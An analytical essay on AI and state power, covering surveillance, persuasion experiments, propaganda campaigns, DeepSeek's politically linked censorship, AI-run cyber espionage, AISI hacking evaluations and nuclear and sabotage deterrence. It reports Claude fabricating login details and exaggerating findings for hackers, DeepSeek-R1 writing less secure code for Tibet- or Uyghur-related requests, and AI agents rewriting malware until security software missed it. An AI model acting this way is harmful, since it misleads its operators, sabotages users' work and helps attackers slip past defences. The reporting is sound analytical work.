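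In July 2025, Venezuela's government signed a memorandum with iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company. iFlytek sells software that identifies a speaker by comparing a recording with a database, and a product that it says detects more than 100 types of politically sensitive content in voice messages. Connected to Venezuela's cameras and ID records, such tools could pick out people by whom they know and where they go, before they attend any protest. But the government hasn't published the full memorandum, and signing it doesn't mean that iFlytek has installed anything, so ASPI's warning is a forecast of what the two could build.

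In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had signed petitions to remove him from office, and circulated their names through the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Xu cites research that found that these voters' earnings fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Officials didn't need AI because they could look up who had signed. Better software would matter most for identifying opponents who have never signed anything.

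US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, but that is little evidence of whether his surveillance system worked against Venezuelans, because a camera network cannot stop a foreign army. Delcy Rodríguez, who had negotiated the iFlytek agreement, became interim president with American backing. ASPI's researchers report that nobody has dismantled the system under her, so a later government, elected or not, could use it.

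### Carnegie's index and three fallen governments

In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that the mean digital repression score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the mean rose from 86 to 91. Scores rose in countries that were already highly repressive, such as China and Russia, but also in the United States, Argentina and Italy.

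The rise in the mean score is easier to interpret than the number of countries above the mean. If every country's score rose by the same amount, the mean would rise but the number of countries above it would stay the same. Because the mean also changed, the increase of five countries above it could reflect a change in the spread of scores. The count does not measure how much worse repression became.

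The index covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. Feldstein and Joshi think AI is a big factor in the rise, and it may be, but the score doesn't separate AI's effect from that of other factors. Ordering phone companies to cut off the internet would count as digital repression, for example, even though it involves no AI. If police switched from watching camera footage themselves to matching faces automatically, the country's score might not rise, depending on how the index counts surveillance. The index also measures only what governments do to people, so it can't show whether this stops them from protesting.

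Three incumbents lost power despite the general trend. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters organised through social media and forced their leaders out of office over nepotism and self-dealing. In Hungary, voters removed an increasingly autocratic government at an election. Feldstein and Joshi partly credit people who exposed corruption and reached the public outside state-controlled media.

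These cases show that phones and social media can still help people bring down a government, but not that AI surveillance fails, because none of the three governments is known to have had anything like Xinjiang's platform. Counting only the governments that fell is also misleading, since the rulers of Belarus and Turkey stayed in power despite large protests. A fair comparison would include every government that faced a serious protest and check whether those with face recognition survived more often than similar ones without it.

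Hungary differs from the other two because its people can oppose the government by voting, without gathering in a square where a camera can see their faces. Surveillance that keeps people off the streets may do little to protect a government that still has to hold elections and count the votes honestly.

### How to separate AI from police numbers and fear

When a city installs face recognition, it often also hires or moves officers and tells the public about it. If protests then fall, the cause could be the software, the officers or the announcement. The best evidence would come from comparing similar districts where only one of these changed.

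| What changes in a district | What a fall in protests would suggest |
|---|---|
| People are told that cameras recognise faces, but the software is off | Fear is enough |
| Face recognition is on, but nobody outside the police knows | Police are finding organisers and stopping them |
| More officers arrive, with no new software | Police numbers are enough |
| Face recognition is on and people know, with the same number of officers | The software and the fear of it work together |

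Running such an experiment would be unethical, but governments sometimes create parts of it by accident. Russia has connected only some of its cameras to AI, so neighbouring districts could have different software but similar police. A technical failure or a court order might also shut a system down overnight. If arrests dropped first and protests returned only after people learned of the shutdown, that would suggest fear of the system had been keeping them from protesting. Elected governments would be easier to study because courts and journalists are more likely to reveal when a system was running, but nearly all the evidence so far is about China.

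Existing studies narrow the possible explanations a little. Cameras alone did not reduce a city's total protests, which suggests that fear of being filmed is not enough. The result in *AI-tocracy* also held when Beraja and colleagues accounted for police hiring. But hiring does not show how many officers are on the street on a given day, and people may fear face recognition much more than an ordinary camera.

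A better study would also have to follow each place for several years, because Chen and Zhan found that compliance fades, and the extra arrests Xu found had stopped by 2017. It would need a count of protests from a source other than the police or the local press. Ideally it would also count failed attempts to organise, such as calls for strikes that never happened, because an absence of protests could mean either that attempts failed or that nobody tried.

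None of these studies covers language models that read people's messages, though a state could now afford to use them on everyone. Such a system might identify the factory worker before she had persuaded any colleagues. Or it might flag her along with thousands of people who were only complaining about their pay, which would make her hard to pick out.

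## Does AI propaganda change what people believe?

Surveillance may stop an unpaid factory worker from organising a march, but she still believes that her employer owes her three months' wages. Propaganda would have to change that belief, or at least whom she blames. A government could use AI to attempt this by producing messages in bulk, holding a separate conversation with each person, or controlling the chatbots that people consult. The best experiments test conversations. The evidence on bulk messages is mostly about how far they spread, and the evidence on chatbots is about what they refuse to do, so there is little evidence on whether either changes beliefs.

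### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AISI funded the work and employs several of the researchers. The preprint first appeared in June 2026, and a revised version adds a follow-up survey from September.

Three of the experiments dealt with political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers compared each persuader's effect with that group's results.

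The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, because the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who had competed at the same task. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

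| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted agreement by about 13 points. Their main advantage seems to have been speed. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI for eight hours, but this didn't significantly improve their results, and they stayed 4.1 points behind. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over these debaters disappeared.

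The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect. The number of accurate claims correlated less closely, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up. A government would therefore lose little by lying in such a conversation, at least until somebody checked its claims. But slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages together, so the experiment can't prove that the number of claims caused the difference.

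In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, though giving away part of a small bonus is very different from abandoning a protest.

Most of the effect faded. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 participants rated the same positions again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

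A lasting shift of 1.9 points is a small average movement along the scale, and does not mean that 1.9 percent of people changed sides. A shift of that size might matter in a close election. It might also grow if a government could repeat the conversation every week, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### Paid volunteers and a distrustful public

The participants had signed up on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and earned about £12 an hour for taking part. Unlike people living under a government they distrust, they had no particular reason to fear their conversation partner or to suspect that a government had chosen its arguments.

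Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people. But someone can oppose a policy without distrusting whoever argues for it. A woman in Minsk who thought the security services ran a chatbot might close it after one message.

People who know that the government runs a chatbot might pretend to agree with it, which is called preference falsification. If many people did this, the chatbot would look more persuasive than it was, because the government would count their answers as successes. A better experiment would tell half the participants that the government ran the chatbot, then collect everyone's opinions anonymously. For now, the results apply best to a government that hides its role.

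These studies also don't show that AI persuades by exploiting what it knows about someone's private life. In the opinion experiments, the researchers instructed the models to persuade people with information. A 14-minute chat with a stranger can't test the effect of the personal agent Amodei fears, which would get to know someone over years.

### Plans, posts and effects

*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes the Chinese companies that help party and government offices steer online discussion. One network of part-time volunteers, organised through the Communist Youth League, has 20 million members. Software assigns and tracks online commentators' tasks, but people still do much of the work. AI can take over some of it, as RT's synthetic presenters may have done in broadcasting, and can write in languages that few Chinese operators know well.

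One of these companies, GoLaxy, grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson of Vanderbilt University published its leaked internal files in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The Record reports that the files run to 399 pages and that Benson was at first very sceptical of them. Defense One (2025) notes that the company seems to follow Beijing's security priorities, although nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls it.

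GoLaxy claimed privately that its "Smart Propaganda System" could target individual internet users and reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, according to a copy of a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database. Vanderbilt University (2025) reports that the company built profiles of thousands of American political figures, and Taipei Times (2026) reports that it also had a database of Taiwanese politicians, including President William Lai. These profiles are evidence of preparation, but they don't show that GoLaxy sent anyone a message.

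Sources agree less about what GoLaxy posted. In an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company was already using AI to manipulate online discussion. Ohlberg, more cautiously, reports that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly still in testing. GoLaxy was also short of money and struggled to create fake people on Facebook. None of this is evidence that anyone in Hong Kong or Taiwan, GoLaxy's reported targets, changed their mind.

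AI companies can sometimes follow a campaign from planning to posting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused in mid-October 2025. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar cases from Russia and Iran, and a commercial campaign aimed at Malaysia.

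| Operation | What its operators planned | What they posted | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | Five lines of attack, plus praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia | Memes, videos and a hashtag | At most 4 views for a YouTube video and 108 for a meme on Pixiv |
| Rybar, a Russian network | Paid interference campaigns in Africa | Comments on X and Telegram under various names | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch |
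| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Finished news copy in several languages | Articles, posts and at least one item on air | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Campaigns in 20 languages | Posts under false identities | Several platforms, including channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards |
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysia | Targeting of voters in all 222 constituencies | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign of spread into real communities |

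The Malaysian case may not be a state operation. A company in Istanbul sold the platform, and one request was for a million fake views for the elected prime minister's account. Anthropic found no evidence that the company won the government contract it wanted.

None of the figures in the table measures belief. Both AI companies rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how widely material spreads, from 1 to 6. Someone who watches a video may find it ridiculous, and some views may come from other fake accounts. The Rybar posts also suggest that AI does little to attract an audience. ChatGPT wrote them all in response to a single request, but the most-viewed account had over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed had 827.

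AI companies mostly see operations that use their own models. The Chinese user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models such as DeepSeek's, which OpenAI can't monitor. A campaign that worked well and stayed hidden would probably be missing from the companies' reports. The reports are therefore good evidence that using AI doesn't guarantee attention, but weak evidence that covert campaigns usually fail.

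### Chatbots that follow the party line

A chatbot has less need to compete for attention, because people come to it with questions. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibits content that might undermine national unity. Under such rules, a government could influence what millions of people learn about a strike or a massacre, and many might not notice what was left out.

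*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, measured some effects of political training on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer. It used 121 versions of the description and sent each version of each task five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

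In tests by CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45 percent of cases. Western models almost always wrote it. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned a complete answer in its recorded reasoning and then refused to give it. CrowdStrike tested the raw model without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the censorship was part of the model. Anyone who downloads a copy gets the censorship too, even in a country whose laws don't require it.

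The model also wrote less secure code for some customers. When no customer was named, 19 percent of its answers contained code vulnerable to attack, compared with 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when requests mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage these customers, though it says it can't determine the cause. It suggests "emergent misalignment" as a possible cause, in which training on one subject unintentionally changes how a model behaves on others. If training taught the model to associate Uyghurs with something bad, the model may also have learned to do bad work when they are mentioned.

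Chance could explain part of the Tibet figure. Each description produced 250 answers, so the gap between 19 and 27.2 percent is about 20 answers. When 120 descriptions are compared with the baseline, a few gaps that large would probably appear by chance. An AI also graded the code, and it correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91 percent of the 85 cases that a person checked.

Insecure code doesn't change anyone's beliefs, but the study suggests that political training can have unintended side effects, perhaps even for the government that required it. A Chinese ministry using this model might get less secure code whenever a task mentioned Tibet.

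Russia has offered models with "local values", which could mean anything from better knowledge of a country's customs to a ban on criticising its ruler. Elected governments could also press companies to change what their chatbots say. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access to the most persuasive models, the companies behind them could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

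A chatbot's refusal to answer is weak evidence about what its users end up believing. Someone who gets no answer about Falun Gong may ask another chatbot or guess why this one refused. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give one group a censored chatbot and a similar group an uncensored one for several months, then compare what the two groups knew and thought.

### Attention, rivals and trust

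The computing needed to talk to everyone would cost a government very little. In the experiments, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, or roughly 2,500 tokens. At the higher price assumed earlier, $2 per million tokens, its replies to 50 million adults would cost about $250,000. Getting each of those adults to talk with it for 14 minutes without being paid would be harder. A government could build a chatbot into services that people have to use, such as passport renewals, but many applicants would not want to discuss politics there.

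Rivals can use the same tools to argue back, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion might help small campaigns compete with richer ones. This is most useful in a country with free elections, whereas a ruler who can block foreign chatbots and jail his opponents may have the tools largely to himself.

Operators' efforts to hide state involvement suggest that people discount messages they know come from a state. A contractor for Russia's Sputnik also fed material to a supposedly independent Telegram channel. The fake Malaysian news site republished Russian and Chinese state media with the sources removed. One Iranian operator wrote that the role of cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so who sends a message may matter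 more than whether AI wrote it.

### Propaganda that persuades nobody

Propaganda could also protect a ruler by making it harder for people to organise. Suppose the unpaid factory worker posts a call for a march, and fake accounts bury it under hundreds of posts about football, so few of her angry colleagues see it. Or the accounts fill the replies with praise for the factory, and each angry colleague concludes that the others are content. In either case the march might not happen, even though an opinion survey would find as much anger as before.

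Some governments clearly try to silence critics online. Ohlberg writes that even simple bot networks can censor by flooding forums at sensitive moments, or by reporting posts in bulk so that platforms remove them. Chinese networks have tried to drown out news of protests. The user in OpenAI's report referred to more than a hundred tactics for silencing critics, including irrelevant posts and attempts to stoke tensions among dissidents. Low view counts matter much less when the aim is to flood a forum than they did in the campaign against Takaichi, because unread posts can still hide the ones people are looking for.

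It is harder to establish whether a flood of posts works. Researchers would have to ask people, before and after the flood, what they think their neighbours believe and whether they would join a protest. Flooding does little against a small private chat whose members know one another, and an obvious flood can alert people that something has happened.

AI might even weaken this kind of propaganda. When millions of volunteers post in support of a government, their posts show other people how many supporters it can mobilise. If everyone knows that one official with a language model could have written the same posts, the number of posts no longer shows that the government has any supporters.

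## Could a lead in AI subdue rival states?

The foreign propaganda campaigns that AI companies have exposed did not come close to bringing down a government. To subdue its rivals, a state would need a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others with losses it is willing to accept. AI might help it cripple their computer systems, overcome their nuclear weapons or make them dependent on its technology. AI might also speed up AI research until nobody else could catch up. States already use AI for hacking and restrict who gets chips and models, but overcoming nuclear weapons and gaining such a lead in research depend mostly on future AI.

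### Spying with AI agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

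The company estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved each break-in and decided what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If four hours of AI work needs ten minutes of review, one operator could run about two dozen attacks at once.

But Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work. The hackers had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic sees this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had no evidence for its accusation, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Anthropic did not publish its reasons for blaming a state.

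In September 2026 Anthropic described another group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. It targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security software began to recognise the group's tools, the group's AI agents altered the tools until the software no longer recognised them. Attackers usually have to start again each time defenders learn to recognise a tool, so automating the repairs removes some of the defenders' advantage.

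Both groups were stealing information. Stolen drone designs may help Russia in its war, but stealing emails doesn't force a government to obey. To subdue a country by hacking alone, a state would have to shut down essential services, such as electricity and payments, and keep them down while engineers tried to restore them.

### What a simulated network leaves out

AISI tests whether AI can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. Taking over its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completing 22 steps on average.

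AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower includes the kind of systems that run industrial equipment, so it is closer to what an attack on a power station would require.

Real networks are usually harder to attack than the ones in AISI's simulations, where the model starts with access, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

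Alert defenders could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If they had a 5 percent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, even an attacker who made no mistakes would get through unnoticed only 19 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance per step, that would fall to about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and real attackers can make some steps much quieter than others. Still, an attacker with a 19 percent chance who tried 100 power companies at once would expect to succeed at about 19 of them. That could be a disaster for their customers, but most of the country would still have electricity and its army could still strike back.

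AI hacking tools are improving fast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI can't tell by how much, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and just six of its tasks take eight hours or more.

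Defenders can use the same hacking models as attackers to find and repair flaws. A state would therefore gain most from a model that its rivals did not have, because it could repair its own systems before they got anything as good. How long this advantage lasted would depend on the size of the state's lead.

### What AI would have to do to nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can lose every other kind of fight and still destroy its enemy's cities. This threat deters attack only if some of the weapons would survive a surprise strike, which is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and on trucks that move around. To break deterrence, a state would need AI to help with some combination of three tasks:

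- *Finding hidden launchers.* AI would have to search satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted signals for nearly every submarine and truck, and keep track of them all until the attacker's weapons arrived.
- *Disabling command.* Hackers could try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Some countries have prepared for this. British prime ministers write letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.
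- *Intercepting missiles.* Defences would have to shoot down whatever the other side still managed to launch, and tell real warheads from decoys.

Being very good at these tasks might not be enough. Imagine a country with 60 launchers, each holding a missile with one warhead. The attacker destroys 95 percent of the launchers, and its defences stop 90 percent of the warheads that remain. Three launchers survive, and the chance that at least one warhead gets through is about 27 percent. If each missile carried four warheads, the chance would be about 72 percent. (This assumes that each interception succeeds or fails independently. A single flaw in the defences could let everything through.)

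Analysts disagree about whether AI could change these numbers enough. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better sensors had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. AI could continue that trend by examining far more sensor data than human analysts can. Sceptics reply that the threatened country can adapt too, for example by building more launchers and decoys or moving its trucks more often. Submarines are especially hard to find because seawater blocks radar, and AI can't analyse a signal that no sensor has picked up.

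They also disagree about how certain a leading state would need to be before attacking. Nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's real missiles, so the leading state would have to rely on an AI's estimate that it had found them all. GTG-1002's operators lost some time when Claude reported discoveries it hadn't made, but if an AI wrongly reported that it had found the last submarine, the one it missed could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

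AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it doesn't break deterrence. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the research organisation RAND warned in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that governments' beliefs about a rival's AI may matter as much as its actual capabilities. A government that fears losing its missiles may decide to launch them at the first warning of an attack, even though that warning could be false.

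Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though, and a strong state can already overpower some of them. The US forces that captured Maduro in Venezuela, for example, faced no nuclear deterrent. AI could make such operations easier, for instance by replacing soldiers whose deaths would upset voters. A state with a lead in AI might therefore dominate its weaker neighbours long before it could safely threaten another nuclear power.

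### Withholding chips and models

A state can also pressure others by controlling technology they need. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China work slowly, because chips already there keep running and the shortage mostly affects later models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the United States has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

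A government can cut off access to a rented model much faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order applied even to citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate its customers by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

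On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune. OpenAI was also asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to DW.

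The order shows that Washington can withdraw the best American models from the whole world almost overnight. It is much weaker evidence that foreign governments would give in to get them back. The models were only days old, so hardly anyone depended on them, and the government presented the order as a security measure, not as a way to win concessions. The threat of losing access would be far more serious for a country like the United Arab Emirates once American companies were running the AI behind half of its government.

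Threats like this also give customers a reason to look for other suppliers. On 16 July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the model Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to release it as an open model on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A country that had lost access to Fable 5 could switch to Kimi K3 and still have AI, though it would be some months behind.

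Rivals can retaliate too. In 2025 China responded to American trade measures by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which many makers of electronics and weapons need. Withholding technology may force a small country to accept bad terms, but it works less well on a large one that can build a substitute or withhold something in return.

### How a lead could compound

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns of a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leading company automates its research first and so extends its lead. The paper is about companies, but a state that controlled the leading company could benefit in the same way.

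The advantage depends on how long the lead is and how fast capability doubles. If both sides follow the same path, the leader's capability is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 8 months | 2 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |
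| 24 months | 8 times | 64 times | About 17 million times |

The middle column is closest to the present. AISI calculates that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every four months since late 2024. Doubling every month is hypothetical.

If AI progresses at a steady rate, a leader who stays a fixed time ahead keeps the same relative advantage. For example, if capability doubles every four months and the follower stays four months behind, the leader will be twice as capable both this year and in ten years. The ratio grows if the follower falls further behind, or if progress speeds up while the delay stays the same. Davidson imagines AI research making three years of progress in four months. At today's pace, three years is nine doublings, so the leader would be 512 times as capable as a rival that had made no progress in those four months.

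Physical technology may not keep up with advances in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, but that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. An AI might design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but an army couldn't use it until somebody had built a factory, tested the interceptor and made thousands of them.

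The follower might also catch up by theft. A 512-fold lead would matter very little if a spy could copy the leading model, although the follower would still need enough chips to run it. If the follower can train its own models on answers from the leader's models, each advance by the leader also helps the follower.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Current estimates of the gap vary widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined the hacking ability of V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. Ahmed's figures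 are from late November.

| Source | What it compares | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Ability in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| The Business Times | LiveBench scores | 3 percent |
| Ahmed | The best models generally | 3 to 6 months, possibly rising to 9 |

With capability doubling every four months, a gap of three to nine months would make the best American models 1.7 to 4.8 times as capable.

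How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails American models depends heavily on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as two-month-old American models. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed more like an eight-month-old American model.

Opinions about Kimi K3 swung even further. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Axios declared the American lead gone. British and American government testers then found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But CAISI, the American tester, cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it comes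 from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### Why a better score is not the same as more power

A general can learn little from a ratio between two AI models' abilities, as CAISI's scale shows. V4 Pro scores 800 points on it and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times better. If V4 Pro solves a task 90 percent of the time, this raises the success rate only to 99 percent. A success rate of 50 percent rises to 93 percent, and one of 1 percent rises to 11 percent.

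A weaker model may be nearly as useful as a stronger one for summarising intercepted letters. The stronger model helps most with tasks that are almost impossible, some of which could be extremely important. Finding a single flaw in a rival's missile command might be worth more than being slightly better at everything else, so even a small lead could be decisive if it happened to produce such a discovery. Without one, a large lead could be useless.

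Benchmarks also don't measure how well AI works against an opponent who responds. A rival state can disconnect its power stations from the internet, hide its missiles or go back to paper orders, even if its AI is a year out of date. Its power also comes from soldiers, factories, food and allies, which don't double every four months. The number of chips also matters, since a state that can run a million copies of a good model may get more done than one that can run a thousand copies of a better one.

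### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might act before a lead in AI becomes decisive. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that a state that expects this has much less reason to try.

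Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would feel threatened by a state's attempt to gain dominance through AI, whether it succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, that state could dominate all the others, and if it failed, the AI might escape control and endanger them all. Rivals' sabotage could start with spying and hidden interference, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally to bombing the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on how such a conflict would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and consider inspections so that states don't have to guess what their rivals are doing.

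The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival has attacked anyone, based on what it thinks the rival is about to build.

A state may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that this makes superintelligence difficult to deter. Spies can count missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from the outside whether it is training a chatbot or automating AI research. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, perhaps without ever releasing them, so public models may understate a rival's progress.

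It is also unclear how much of a lead would justify sabotage. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Beijing may find it just as hard to say how large a US lead is too large. If the limit is vague, one state can cross it unknowingly, and another can claim that it has been crossed whenever this is convenient.

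Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or what the researchers know. An attack that delayed the leader by four months would cancel a four-month lead, but a leader that started a year ahead would still be eight months ahead. A leader with the best hacking AI might also have the best defences against hacking, in which case its rivals would have to either bomb the project or do nothing.

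Supporters can reply that sabotage doesn't have to be perfect to deter. A leader who expects years of broken equipment and corrupted training data may prefer a deal. States will also be tempted to sabotage each other even if no one calls it a strategy, and agreed limits could make this less dangerous. That is a reason to discuss limits, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

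### The danger of striking first

A government that believes it is about to become powerless has a reason to attack while it still can. If its rival's AI doubled in capability every four months, that AI would be eight times as capable after a year of negotiation. If it doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as capable. The faster the government expects its rival to improve, the riskier it is to wait for better information. The state with the lead might expect such an attack and strike first. An elected government could reason this way as easily as a dictatorship.

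Both governments would be acting on estimates as unreliable as those for Kimi K3, and such estimates are not a sound basis for bombing a data centre. An American official reading the headlines might have thought in July 2026 that the US lead had vanished, and by late November that it might grow to nine months. A Chinese official could just as easily conclude, wrongly, that the United States was about to win.

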